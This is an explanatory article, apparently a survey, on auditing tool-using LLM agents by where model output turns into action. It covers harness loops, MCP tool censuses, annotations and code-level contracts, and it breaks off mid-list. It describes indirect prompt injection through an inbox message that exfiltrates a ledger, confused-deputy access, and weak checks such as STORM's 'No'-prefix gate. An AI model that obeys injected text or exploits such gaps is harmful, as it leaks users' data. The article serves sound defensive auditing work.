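# Auditing and threat modelling of tool-using LLM agents by their points of action

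## How a tool-using agent turns text into action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. A tool-using agent combines an LLM with ordinary software that reads the model's output and carries out any operation specified in it, such as looking up a customer record, paying a bill, sending a message or running a command on someone's computer.

A *point of action* is a place in an agent system where model output causes an operation with an effect outside the model. Auditors and security engineers therefore want to know where these places are, what data can reach each one, and what would stop a harmful operation there. "Point of action" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard term. Papers in the field use "sinks", "security-sensitive operations", "critical nodes" or "action tools".

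Developers often summarise the design as agent = model + harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, credit an engineer at the software company LangChain with popularising this formula. The *harness* is the ordinary software that calls the model, reads its reply, runs the chosen tool and returns the result. A *tool* is a function or service that the model can call through the harness. Some writers use the term "harness" more broadly. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), for instance, also includes where the system stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop.

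### One turn of the loop

A turn begins when the harness builds a request containing the user's instruction, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and a description of each available tool, with its name, purpose and arguments. The model receives these descriptions but not the tools' code. The harness sends the request from an *LLM call site*, a place in program code that queries a language model and uses its response. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly.

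The model then replies with prose, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is only text in an agreed format, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives an example call for a literature search, which consists of a tool name and a query between two markers that the harness looks for. The harness parses the call and picks the matching function. The sample code in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide does this by branching on the name. If the name is `send_email`, the program passes the recipient and body to its mail function, and if it doesn't recognise the name, it raises an error.

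The tool now runs under some identity. A mail server or database requires credentials, and an operating system runs every program under an account. The identity may be the user's, the developer's or that of a shared service account. It determines what the operation can access, and the model's reply need not mention it.

Finally, the harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may output another tool call. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or when the loop reaches a limit. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) follows the same cycle, but after each result it also checks whether the conversation has grown too long and needs compressing.

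The branch that runs the tool is sometimes outside the application's own code. Anthropic offers web search and code execution as tools that run on its own servers, usually before the reply reaches the application. A reviewer who reads only the application's code will find the setting that enables such a tool, but not the code that executes it. The branch can also be in a software library. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* executes calls automatically, and Anthropic tells developers who need human approval or conditional execution to write the loop themselves.

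### An office assistant with four tools

In an invented example, developers give a small wholesale firm's assistant four tools. `read_inbox` fetches messages from the user's mailbox, and `query_accounts` looks up entries in the customer ledger. `send_email` sends a message from the user's address. `run_command` executes a command on the firm's server, and the developers added it so the assistant could convert spreadsheets.

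A bookkeeper asks an agent to check whether Harlow Ltd has paid its March invoice and to send a reminder if it hasn't. The model's first reply is a call to `read_inbox`, in case Harlow has written about the invoice. The harness fetches two messages and returns them. The model's next reply is a call to `query_accounts`, and the ledger shows that the invoice is unpaid. The model then produces a call to `send_email` with Harlow's address and a polite, four-sentence reminder. Its last reply is prose, telling the bookkeeper that the reminder has been sent. The model doesn't need `run_command` for this task, but the tool is available in every request.

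| Model's reply | Where it becomes an operation | Credentials in use | Effect outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to `read_inbox` | The mail client requests the messages | The bookkeeper's mailbox token | Almost none on the mail server; outsiders' text enters the conversation |
| Call to `query_accounts` | The database runs the query | A service account that can read every customer's ledger | Almost none on the database; confidential figures enter the conversation |
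| Call to `send_email` | The mail server accepts the message | The bookkeeper's mailbox token | A message leaves the firm |
| Call to `run_command` (not used here) | The operating system starts a process | The server account that the harness runs under | Whatever that account may do |
| Closing prose | Nowhere; the harness displays it | None | The bookkeeper reads it |

An agent's account of its actions is weak evidence of what it did. If the model had written its closing sentence without first calling `send_email`, the bookkeeper would have read the same words, but Harlow would have received no email.

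### The loop in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the loop a compact mathematical form. At step $t$ the agent draws an action from the model:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p,\ \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1},\ M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the language model and $p$ is the user's prompt, such as the bookkeeper's request. $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the *trajectory*, the list of all earlier actions, each paired with its result. $M_t$ is memory that persists across tasks, and it includes the system prompt. The action $a_t$ is either a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user. The sign $\sim$ means the action is a random draw, so the same inputs can give a different action on another run.

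The world then responds:

$$(E_t,\ \mathrm{obs}_t) = h(E_{t-1},\ a_t)$$

$E$ is the state of the environment, which for the office assistant means the mailbox, the ledger and the server. The function $h$ turns the old state and the action into a new state $E_t$ and an *observation* $\mathrm{obs}_t$, the result that the model sees. The pair $(a_t, \mathrm{obs}_t)$ is added to the trajectory, and the next step begins.

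To judge whether an action is secure, Siu and colleagues collect everything relevant into an *execution context*:

$$C_t = (p,\ \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{\mathrm{auth},t},\ G)$$

The set $S_{\mathrm{auth},t}$ contains the people and systems that have authenticated themselves at that moment, which includes the bookkeeper but not the writer of an incoming email. In the permission graph $G$, an arrow from one party to another means that the first may access or influence the second.

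An action then has to pass four tests. First, the user's objective must be permitted, and the run as a whole must still serve it. Second, the particular action must serve that objective. Third, the instructions behind the action must come from an authenticated party, unless the action clearly serves the task without them. Fourth, the permission graph must allow each piece of information in the call to go where the call sends it. Siu and colleagues present these as ideal tests that real defences can only approximate, since nobody can be certain which sentence in a long conversation caused a given call.

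Whether an agent's action is secure depends on both the action and its context. The same instruction to delete a file can be routine when the owner asked for a clean-up and an attack when it came from a web page.

However, the formalism leaves out details needed to find points of action in a real program. It draws $a_t$ straight from the model, which omits the parser, and it includes the tool's code in $h$. It also assumes that each action finishes before the next one starts, but not all production harnesses work that way. Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, that it treats all the calls in one reply as a batch and can run them in parallel, so one reply can start several operations before the model has seen the result of any.

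### Same words, different effects

Suppose the model produces the sentence "Send Harlow's account history to the address in the latest message." In a chatbot, the bookkeeper reads the sentence on a screen, perhaps notices that the address looks odd, and does nothing. If the office assistant's model produces the equivalent call to `send_email`, the account history is sent before anyone has looked at the address, unless something checks the call first. A person no longer has to carry out what the model wrote, and this is common. In 40 open-source agent systems, Weng and colleagues traced 48% of model outputs into control flow or execution.

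*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), treats the model's output as a proposal that the harness must validate and then dispatch or reject. So the effect of a reply depends on much more than the model.

Whether a model's reply becomes an action depends first on the parser. Weng and colleagues describe a coding agent, Codewhale, that ran a reply as a Python program whenever the reply contained a certain kind of code block. With a different parser, the same reply would have been a code sample for the user to read. Codewhale checked only that the reply contained code. It asked for no approval and used no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what running code can reach), though its documentation called the feature "sandboxed".

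The tool's code also determines how much of the operation the model can specify. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the program already has. In its example, if the user has already picked an order from a menu, the code should supply the order number to the refund tool instead of the model. The model can then still trigger a refund at the wrong time, but it can't choose whose order to refund. The office assistant's `send_email` could similarly take a customer number instead of a free-form address.

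The effect of a tool call also depends on where the tool runs and what it is allowed to access. In a study of eleven coding harnesses, Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ship with operating-system sandboxes, while Aider has none and Pi leaves one out by design. The same call to delete a folder could therefore fail in one harness and succeed in another.

An agent's credentials can also exceed the rights of the person using it. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when it uses its own wider permissions to do something that the requester could not do directly. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salaries. The office assistant's `query_accounts` tool has the same weakness. If a temporary clerk may see only one region's customers, but the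 tool queries the ledger through a service account that can read all of them, the clerk can see the rest by asking the assistant.

### Sources, sinks and what stands between them

Much of the vocabulary for auditing agents comes from older work on software security. A *source* is a place where untrusted or secret data enters the system, though Siu and colleagues use the word more broadly for any person or system that produces information, trusted or not. A *sink* is an operation that can do harm if the wrong data reaches it, such as a shell command or an outgoing message. In the office assistant, `read_inbox` is a source of untrusted text and `query_accounts` is a source of secrets, while `send_email` and `run_command` are sinks. Points of action and sinks overlap, but a harmless lookup is a point of action and not a sink.

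*Static analysis* examines program code without running it, and *taint analysis* tracks whether data from a source can reach a sink. Both run into trouble at the LLM call site because, as *Sightline* (2026) points out, no code describes what happens inside the call. An analysis program either loses track of the data there or treats the whole output as tainted.

*Prompt injection* is text in the model's input that makes the model act against the user's or operator's wishes. In the indirect kind, the text arrives from outside, in an email or a web page. For the office assistant, this would be a message in the inbox that leads the model to email ledger entries to a stranger. Siu and colleagues reserve the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where an unauthenticated party's instruction causes an action that fails to serve the user's task. This excludes a recipe's oven temperature, which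 is also an instruction from an unauthenticated writer but one that a cooking assistant ought to follow. The narrower definition makes injection harder to detect, because a filter that checks only the text has no information about the task.

A *guard* is a check or restriction that can stop or narrow an operation. Weng and colleagues sort these constraints by how firmly they hold. The weakest exist only in the prompt. For example, the developers of the office assistant might write that it must never email anyone outside the customer list, but this rule would fail whenever the model erred or injected text overrode it. A code-checked constraint is stronger because the program compares the address with the list and rejects a mismatch, so only a bug in the check can break it. The strongest constraints remove the capability, for example by leaving out the `send_email` tool. This works only if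 no other tool can send email, and `run_command` very probably can.

A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. There is one between the firm's mailbox and the people who write to it. There is another if the firm uses tools from an outside supplier. The *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a widely used standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers, makes this easy. When it released a new version in July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

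A Model Context Protocol (MCP) call is a short message containing the name of a tool and its arguments. Since the protocol's July version, calls over the web also carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can allow or refuse the call without opening the message. The header shows that an agent is calling `send_email`, but not who will get the email. The MCP specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the application to get the user's consent before invoking any of them. It also tells developers to distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. The protocol can't enforce these rules, and the specification leaves enforcement to application developers.

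A *threat model* describes what needs protecting, who or what could harm it, by what route, and what defences are in place. Siu and colleagues' threat model covers attackers who want to read private data or make an agent act without authority. They can write prompts, plant text in material the agent will read, or corrupt its memory, but they can't tamper with the model's training or the program's code. A first threat model for the office assistant might start with the customer ledger as the thing to protect and the firm's correspondents as possible attackers, since any of them can put text in front of the model. The route runs from `read_inbox` through the model to `query_accounts` and out through `send_email`, and none of the parts described so far would block it.

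## Sorting tools by what they can change

The simplest way to map an agent's points of action is to list its tools and sort them by what they can change. An auditor can do this from the tool descriptions alone. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) did it for 177,436 publicly available tools.

### Stein's scheme

The main division is by *direct impact*. Perception tools fetch or read data. Reasoning tools analyse it, make plans or manage the agent's memory. Action tools modify something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Stein took these classes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also splits each class by function. Action tools, for instance, include those that log in to accounts, run code, operate a computer through its screen, control machinery or contact people.

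Stein also separates tools by *generality*. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's service, while a general-purpose tool gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer. For example, a tool that sends cryptocurrency through the exchange Coinbase is a narrow action tool, and Desktop Commander, which can run any command on a user's machine, is a general one.

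To estimate the stakes, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. In an O\*NET survey, workers report how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100. Stein matched every tool to a task and the task to an occupation, then used the occupation's score to measure the tool's stakes. Scores below 50 are low, 50 to 75 medium, and above 75 high.

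The office assistant's tools would sort roughly like this:

| Tool | Direct impact | Generality | Occupation likely to set the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Perception | Narrow (one mailbox) | Office administration |
| `query_accounts` | Perception | Narrow (one database) | Bookkeeping |
| `send_email` | Action | Narrow (one mail service) | Office administration |
| `run_command` | Action | General (whatever the server account can reach) | Computer systems administration |

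An auditor using the table would start with the last two rows. But the table puts `read_inbox` and `query_accounts` in the same class, even though `read_inbox` brings in strangers' text and `query_accounts` confidential figures. The stakes column is even cruder, because it gives `run_command` the same score as a systems administrator's decisions whether the tool runs on a spare laptop or on the machine that holds the payroll.

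Stein gave each MCP server a single generality label, reasoning that the tools on one server usually work in the same environment. If the wholesale firm put all four of its tools on one server, they would all get the same label, and it would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Collecting and labelling 177,436 tools

Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). The other main source was Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Together with two published lists, these gave 73,338 candidates. Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to filter out documentation and unrelated code, and also removed duplicates and servers that didn't clearly describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

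Sonnet 4.5 also did the sorting. For direct impact, it received a tool's name, description and input format, along with a summary of the server, and picked one function from a numbered menu. The 18,796 task statements in O\*NET don't fit into one prompt, so the model first chose one of 12 broad domains, then one of about 33 clusters, then one of about 47 tasks. The sorting relied on developers' descriptions, so a tool whose code does more than described would get the wrong label.

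Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning then labelled samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. Stein reports how often they agreed with the model, and also gives Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement among several raters for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

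| What the raters labelled | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact of a tool | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad task domain of a server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Generality of a server | 72% | 0.3 |

The figures on action tools are therefore more reliable than those on general-purpose tools. People choosing between only two generality labels will often agree by chance. Stein found the finer O\*NET matches less reliable than the broad domains and reported domain results only at the top level. The stakes scores still depend on the finer matches, but Stein found that those matches are about as reliable as the broad domains once they are grouped into families of occupations.

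### From 27% to 65%

The number of published tools shows what developers have built. To estimate how much the tools are used, Stein counted downloads from NPM and PyPI, the registries where programmers get JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, had download records there.

Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the later growth came from tools for browser automation and computer control, including Playwright, Microsoft's server for operating a web browser. Only 36% of published tools are for action, while 51% are for perception, meaning they read. Action tools have a larger share of downloads because the servers people install most contain many of them.

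The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a short summary of the same study, gives the rise as 24% to 65%. Both the summary and the paper use the share of monthly downloads. The summary probably used an earlier version of the data, since several of its other numbers differ slightly from the paper's and some of its series stop in January 2026 instead of February, but the Institute doesn't explain the difference. Downloads were very low at the start (about 80,000 a month in January 2025, against 14 million in February 2026), so a small revision could easily change the first percentage. The paper's starting figure of 27% is the better one to cite because the paper sets out its methods in full.

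Both figures depend on an assumption about what a download means. The registries record downloads of whole servers, not of single tools, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If server $s$ has $d_s$ downloads and $n_s$ tools, of which $a_s$ are action tools, this gives:

$$\text{action share} = \frac{\sum_s d_s\, a_s}{\sum_s d_s\, n_s}$$

Suppose people install two servers 1,000 times each: a browser server with 16 action tools and 4 perception tools, and a document-search server with 2 perception tools. Counting each tool once per installation, action tools make up 16,000 of 22,000, or 73%, even though half the installations are of a server that can't change anything. A developer who split one of the browser server's action tools into five would raise that share without changing what agents do.

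Just 13 servers account for 79% of NPM downloads, and Stein acknowledges that mislabelling a few popular servers could affect the results.

### What a download can show

Download counts measure installations, not tool calls. A programmer who sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may add a download each day, while a company that installs a server once and calls it a million times adds only one. The counts also leave out cached copies, private mirrors, remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude. Stein warns that the counts may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

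Developers seem to be overrepresented in the download data. Software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery, which counts uses itself and includes remotely hosted servers. Location data exist only for some PyPI downloads. About half of those came from the United States, but PyPI's users are disproportionately Western.

The rise to 65% is decent evidence that interest has moved towards tools that act. It isn't evidence that 65% of what agents do is action, and it doesn't measure how often those actions went wrong.

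Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than Stein's trend line predicted. But the line explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so being above it doesn't mean much. Stein also found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with those occupations' lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

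### Payments, and a proposal for governments

Stein tested the method as an early-warning system for payments by AI agents, in a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Sonnet 4.5 scored each server 0 if it had nothing to do with payments, 1 if it could only show payment information, 2 if it could create a payment request, 3 if it could pay through a service such as PayPal, and 4 if it could pay directly, for example by transferring cryptocurrency. Six human raters agreed with the model 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

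The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also describes this count more loosely, as servers with "any tools for payments", so it may include some that can't complete a payment. Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency, which worries financial regulators because they have less oversight of it and its payments are harder to reverse.

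That is roughly a 34-fold increase, but the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate as everything else. The absolute number may still matter more to a regulator, since a thousand ways for software to spend money is a lot regardless of how many other tools exist.

Stein proposes that governments monitor the tools available to agents as well as model outputs, mainly because public tools appear early. An unofficial Google Calendar server was on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their chatbots in April and August 2025, respectively. Public repositories are also easy to scan automatically.

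This kind of monitoring doesn't show regulators who uses a tool or for what, and it misses tools that banks build themselves. Stein therefore recommends it as a first scan, to help officials decide where to conduct interviews or request usage data. For payments, the follow-up could measure agents' share of all transactions, whether they cluster in certain markets or hours, and whether many agents behave alike at the same time.

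The method would stop working if agents wrote their own tools as needed, because nobody would publish those tools. Stein's data show signs of movement in that direction, with traces of AI coding assistants in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. But those servers were still published, and a person presumably decided to build most of them.

### A larger collection with a stricter question

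Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) covers 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers, which the AI company collected from seven public directories in May 2026. This is about four times Stein's count from three months earlier, at least partly because Cohere searched more directories and Stein left out GitHub projects without a star.

Cohere also asked whether a tool can carry out a whole O\*NET task by itself, rather than just inform a person or handle one step. A language model judged that only 2.6% of the tools (about 18,000) could. No tools matched 419 of the 923 occupations.

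The low percentage shouldn't reassure an auditor, because a tool that can't do a bookkeeper's job can still do a good deal of damage. `send_email` would probably fail Cohere's test, since sending a reminder is only one step in collecting a debt, but it could also send the customer ledger to a stranger.

Cohere's result casts some doubt on Stein's stakes scores. Stein matched each tool to the closest O\*NET task, but Cohere found that the closest task is usually a poor fit. When Cohere grouped the unmatched tools, 693 of the 1,136 categories that described work were fragments of recorded tasks. A score for an occupation's decisions may be a poor measure of the stakes of a tool that handles a fragment of one task.

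Cohere calls 2.6% a floor because companies keep many internal tools private. If the model's judgements are right, the true number of matching tools is at least as high as Cohere's count. But the percentage is a floor only if private tools complete whole tasks more often than public ones, which Cohere thinks plausible. Like Stein's count of published tools, the collection shows which tools are available, not how much they are used.

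### Labels that tools declare about themselves

Stein and Cohere had to infer effects from descriptions, but MCP also lets a server declare them. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's definition may include optional *annotations* about its behaviour. The Model Context Protocol schema, which defines the format of messages, has four that concern effects:

| Label | Meaning if true | Default if absent |
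|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that aren't read-only. An application that follows the defaults will treat an unlabelled tool as one that can destroy data and reach the outside world.

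For the office assistant, `query_accounts` is read-only and closed to outside systems. `read_inbox` is read-only but open, because anyone can write to the mailbox. `send_email` is open and not repeatable, since a second call sends a second copy. An honest developer could set its `destructiveHint` to false, because an email adds a message and deletes nothing. But the firm can't take the message back, and none of the four labels means "irreversible".

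An application can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It might run read-only tools without asking and show a warning before destructive ones. This is safe only if the labels are true, and the specification's warning about descriptions from untrusted servers also applies to labels. A server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, as the Model Context Protocol project (2026) pointed out in a March post.

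During the design discussion, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what an application could do with a label it can't trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each application decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably base rules on their labels, unlike someone who has installed a stranger's server. But according to the Model Context Protocol project, most applications treat installation as a sign of trust and don't distinguish further between servers. Many servers also have no labels, and applications vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

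The labels are useful for drawing up a first list, but they can't guarantee anything about it. The project recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs certainty that a tool can't leak data. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether the four labels are adequate, and six proposals for changes are open.

### When one entry allows almost anything

The accurate labels for `run_command` are possibly destructive, open to the outside, not read-only and not safely repeatable. A tool with no labels gets the same four by default, so labelling `run_command` accurately gives an auditor no new information.

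`run_command` causes trouble because its argument is a short program, which lets the model choose the operation. With `send_email`, the developers fixed the operation, and the model supplies only a recipient and some text. A model using `run_command` could convert a spreadsheet, delete a folder, contact another server or, if the account running the command has access, read the ledger without calling `query_accounts`. Commands can also start other programs or write new ones, so there is no complete list of what `run_command` permits.

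A browser tool is hard to classify by what it can change, because every website brings its own actions. The same click tool can turn a page on a news site and approve a transfer on a bank's site where the user has logged in. A mouse-and-keyboard tool is even harder to classify, because its arguments may be only a pair of screen coordinates, and their effect depends on what is on the screen.

Stein found that servers offering general-purpose access grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and that 94% of those downloads involved action capabilities. Their share of published servers stayed at about 21%, so the growth came from what people installed. The exact percentages are uncertain because agreement on this label was low (kappa of 0.3). Counts of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers also leave out command-line tools that agent makers build in. The MCP project considers unrestricted shell access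 equally dangerous whether it comes from MCP or from the agent's own software.

This weakens the case for monitoring public tools, as Stein recognises. A government can see that cryptocurrency transfer tools are spreading, but it can't tell from download counts whether agents are using a browser tool to make payments, book trains or download malware. Stein suggests also tracking *skills*, published workflows that combine tools for a particular job. A skill for filing tax returns would reveal something about the sector even if the only tool it used was a browser. This helps only where people publish their workflows, and an agent can use a browser without a skill.

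For a single agent, an auditor has to check what the surrounding system lets a tool reach, not just the tool's name. For `run_command`, that means checking the server account's permissions, its network connections and any sandbox around it, none of which appear in a list of tools. The wholesale firm's developers only wanted to convert spreadsheets, so a tool that took a file and returned it in another format would have been enough, and about as easy to classify as `read_inbox`.

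## Following model outputs forward through the program

A list of tools leaves out whatever an agent does without a tool call. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 possible paths from a model's decision to its effect. On one of them, the harness parses the model's reply and then changes a file, starts a process or opens a connection, with no tool call to authorise. They give the coding agent Aider as an example. They conclude from the design that a gateway that checks tool calls can't check this path, but they didn't include it in their experiments.

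An auditor can find such places by starting where the program calls the model and following each reply forward to whatever uses it. The alternative is to start from a dangerous operation and trace backward. Weng and colleagues traced replies forward in 40 open-source agent systems, then asked whether the surrounding code checked each reply well enough.

### From call site to consumer

Weng and colleagues first parsed the source code to find every place that might reach a model, including calls that pass through several helper functions. This gave 1,226 candidates. An LLM agent then decided whether each one called a model or only wrapped or relayed a call. After assigning the wrappers and relays to the calls they served, they had 496 call sites. Because they didn't run the systems' code at this stage, they could cover paths that tests rarely exercise. But this kind of search can miss a call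 whose target the program chooses while running. The human reviewers added the missed sites they found.

One reply can contain several results with different uses, so a second LLM agent split each reply into *typed outputs*. It labelled each output with one operation, according to what the program asks the model to do:

| Operation | What the program asks for |
|---|---|
| Generate | New free-form content, such as a report or code |
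| Compress | A shorter version of the input that drops detail |
| Extract | Structured values copied from the input |
| Transform | A rewrite that keeps the meaning |
| Select | The next action, tool or resource |
| Classify | A label from a fixed set |
| Score | A value on a scale |
| Delegate | A whole task carried out by another agent |
| Transcode media | Something other than text, such as speech |
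| Embed | A list of numbers that represents a text, for use in search |

This gave 917 outputs. A third agent then followed each output to every place that used it and labelled the kind of consumer:

| Consumer | What the program does with the output | Decision-relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Uses it to decide which operations run | Yes |
| Executed | Runs it, for example as code or a database query | Yes |
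| Machine value | Stores or passes it as data, without changing which operations run | No |
| Model context | Puts it in a prompt or a model's memory | No |
| Retrieval index | Adds it to a search index | No |
| Human display | Shows it to the end user | No |
| Evaluation metric | Counts it towards a score | No |

The operation and the consumer are independent labels, because a program can either show generated text to a user or parse the same text into a tool call.

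An output is *decision-relevant* if it reaches control flow or the program executes it. If $E(o)$ is the set of consumer types that output $o$ reaches, then:

$$\mathrm{dec}(o) \iff E(o) \cap \{\text{control flow},\ \text{executed}\} \neq \varnothing$$

Decision relevance depends on what an output can reach, so an output still counts as decision-relevant even if, on a particular run, the program would have done the same thing without it.

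### One reply from the office assistant

The office assistant's model calls `send_email` to remind Harlow Ltd about its invoice. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model's reply has a text block, a block with the tool's name and arguments, and a stop reason. The text might be "The March invoice is unpaid, so I'll send a reminder."

| Part of the reply | Operation | Consumers | Decision-relevant? |
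|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence to the bookkeeper | Generate | Human display, model context | No |
| The choice of `send_email`, with its arguments | Select | Control flow, model context | Yes |

Both parts go into model context because the harness sends the whole conversation back on the next turn. The tool call also reaches control flow because the harness branches on the tool's name.

The result depends on how the auditor splits the reply. Weng and colleagues give picking a tool together with its arguments as an example of the select operation, so the call above is one output. If an auditor treated the recipient's address as a separate output, it would be a machine value, because the mail function does the same thing whatever the address is. The address would then not be decision-relevant, even though a wrong one could send the customer ledger to a stranger. The argument to `run_command`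 doesn't have this problem, because the server executes it.

The stop reason also affects control flow. Anthropic tells developers to continue the loop while the stop reason is "tool_use", so a reply containing only prose ends the loop. If that effect counted, nearly every reply in such a loop would be decision-relevant, and the label would no longer help anyone decide what to read first.

### Where the 917 outputs go

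The 40 systems include coding agents, research assistants, personal assistants and programs that operate a browser. Each has more than 5,000 GitHub stars, and together they contain 13.4 million lines of code in four languages. Weng and colleagues left out plain chatbots, demonstrations and frameworks that don't include a working agent.

Of the 917 outputs, 437 (48%) are decision-relevant. These include 90% of select outputs and 80% of classify outputs, but also 35% of generated texts. Because generating text is by far the most common operation, generated texts make up 40% of all decision-relevant outputs. The programs execute 66 of the generated texts as code. Free text is much harder to check than a label from a fixed set, because the program can't compare it with a short list of acceptable answers.

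Of the decision-relevant outputs, 73% go only to the program or other models, never to a person. The office assistant's call to `send_email` would be in this group, since the bookkeeper sees a report of the email but not the call. The labels record whether a user sees an output but not when, so users may see some of the remaining 27% only after the program has acted.

In six systems, one model's output feeds another in a chain of calls, in one case through 12 steps. An instruction injected early in a chain could therefore influence a decision several calls later without anyone seeing it on the way. Including outputs that reach a decision through a chain raises the decision-relevant share from 48% to 54%.

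The pooled percentages describe individual agents poorly. Among coding agents alone, the decision-relevant share ranges from 0% to 100%. Agents also contribute very different numbers of call sites, so a large and widely used agent can have very little influence on the pooled percentages. OpenAI's Codex has two of the 496 call sites, while JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, and STORM, a research system that writes Wikipedia-like articles, together have 97.

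### A safety gate that looks for "No"

STORM shows why it helps to look at the code that consumes a model's output as well as the prompt. Before researching a topic, STORM uses a model to check whether the topic is appropriate. The prompt specifies an answer of either "Yes." or "No" followed by a numbered reason. This is a classify output that reaches control flow, because the program uses the answer to decide whether to continue.

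The code, however, tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic after any other reply, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer. Someone who read only the prompt would conclude that STORM's check has two possible answers. Accepting only the exact word "Yes." would make rejection the default, but STORM would then sometimes reject a good topic because the model phrased its approval differently.

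### Contracts around a model call

Weng and colleagues describe the checks around a call as a *contract*, a term from software engineering. A contract, written $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$, states the condition $P$ that must be true before the code $C$ runs and the condition $Q$ that the code guarantees afterwards. For an ordinary function, programmers can inspect or test the code to establish that $Q$ holds. A model's behaviour isn't fixed by the program's code, so $Q$ holds only where the program checks the model's reply.

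Weng and colleagues use contracts to measure existing programs, but the idea of contracts for model calls is slightly older. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, proposed a software layer that would apply a contract to every LLM call and try to steer a failing reply towards compliance, though success would remain probabilistic.

Their contract for a call has three parts:

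$$K = K_{\mathrm{pre}} \cup K_{\mathrm{prompt}} \cup K_{\mathrm{post}}$$

$K_{\mathrm{pre}}$ contains the conditions for making the call. For example, the office assistant might require that the bookkeeper has named a customer who exists in the ledger. $K_{\mathrm{prompt}}$ covers the request, including its instructions, the required format of the reply and settings such as the length limit. $K_{\mathrm{post}}$ determines which replies the program accepts, for example by requiring that the tool named in the reply is one of the four available.

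Each constraint also has one of three assurance levels, in order of strength:

$$\text{prompt-only} \prec \text{code-checked} \prec \text{capability-bound}$$

These are the three strengths of guard from the first section: a request in the prompt, a check in the program's code, and the removal of the capability.

The 40 systems implement 5,017 constraints, of which 70.5% are checked by code and 7.6% are capability-bound. Code checks 97% of the constraints that apply after the call, while 67% of those in the prompt are prompt-only. Some prompt-only constraints, such as an instruction to reason carefully, have no simple check, but 268 of them concern form, which code could verify. For example, the prompt in the financial agent TradingAgents calls for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

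Most of the code after a model call keeps the program running. The most common mechanisms extract the usable part of a reply (557 constraints) or handle errors and retries (479). Only 114 constraints check that a value is on an allowed list or within a range. Developers don't seem to put stronger protection where the stakes are higher. At decision-relevant call sites, 20.5% of constraints are prompt-only, close to the 22.1% elsewhere, and 6.7% are capability-bound, compared with 9.8% elsewhere.

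### Working out which checks are missing

An auditor can count the checks in a program by reading it, but a missing check leaves no trace in the code. To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues needed an independent account of what each call site ought to guarantee. They used four LLM agents with separate contexts:

1. The first read the code and wrote a *functional specification*, which describes what the call is for without describing how the program checks it. Every statement had to stay true if someone replaced the prompt format, parser and guards.
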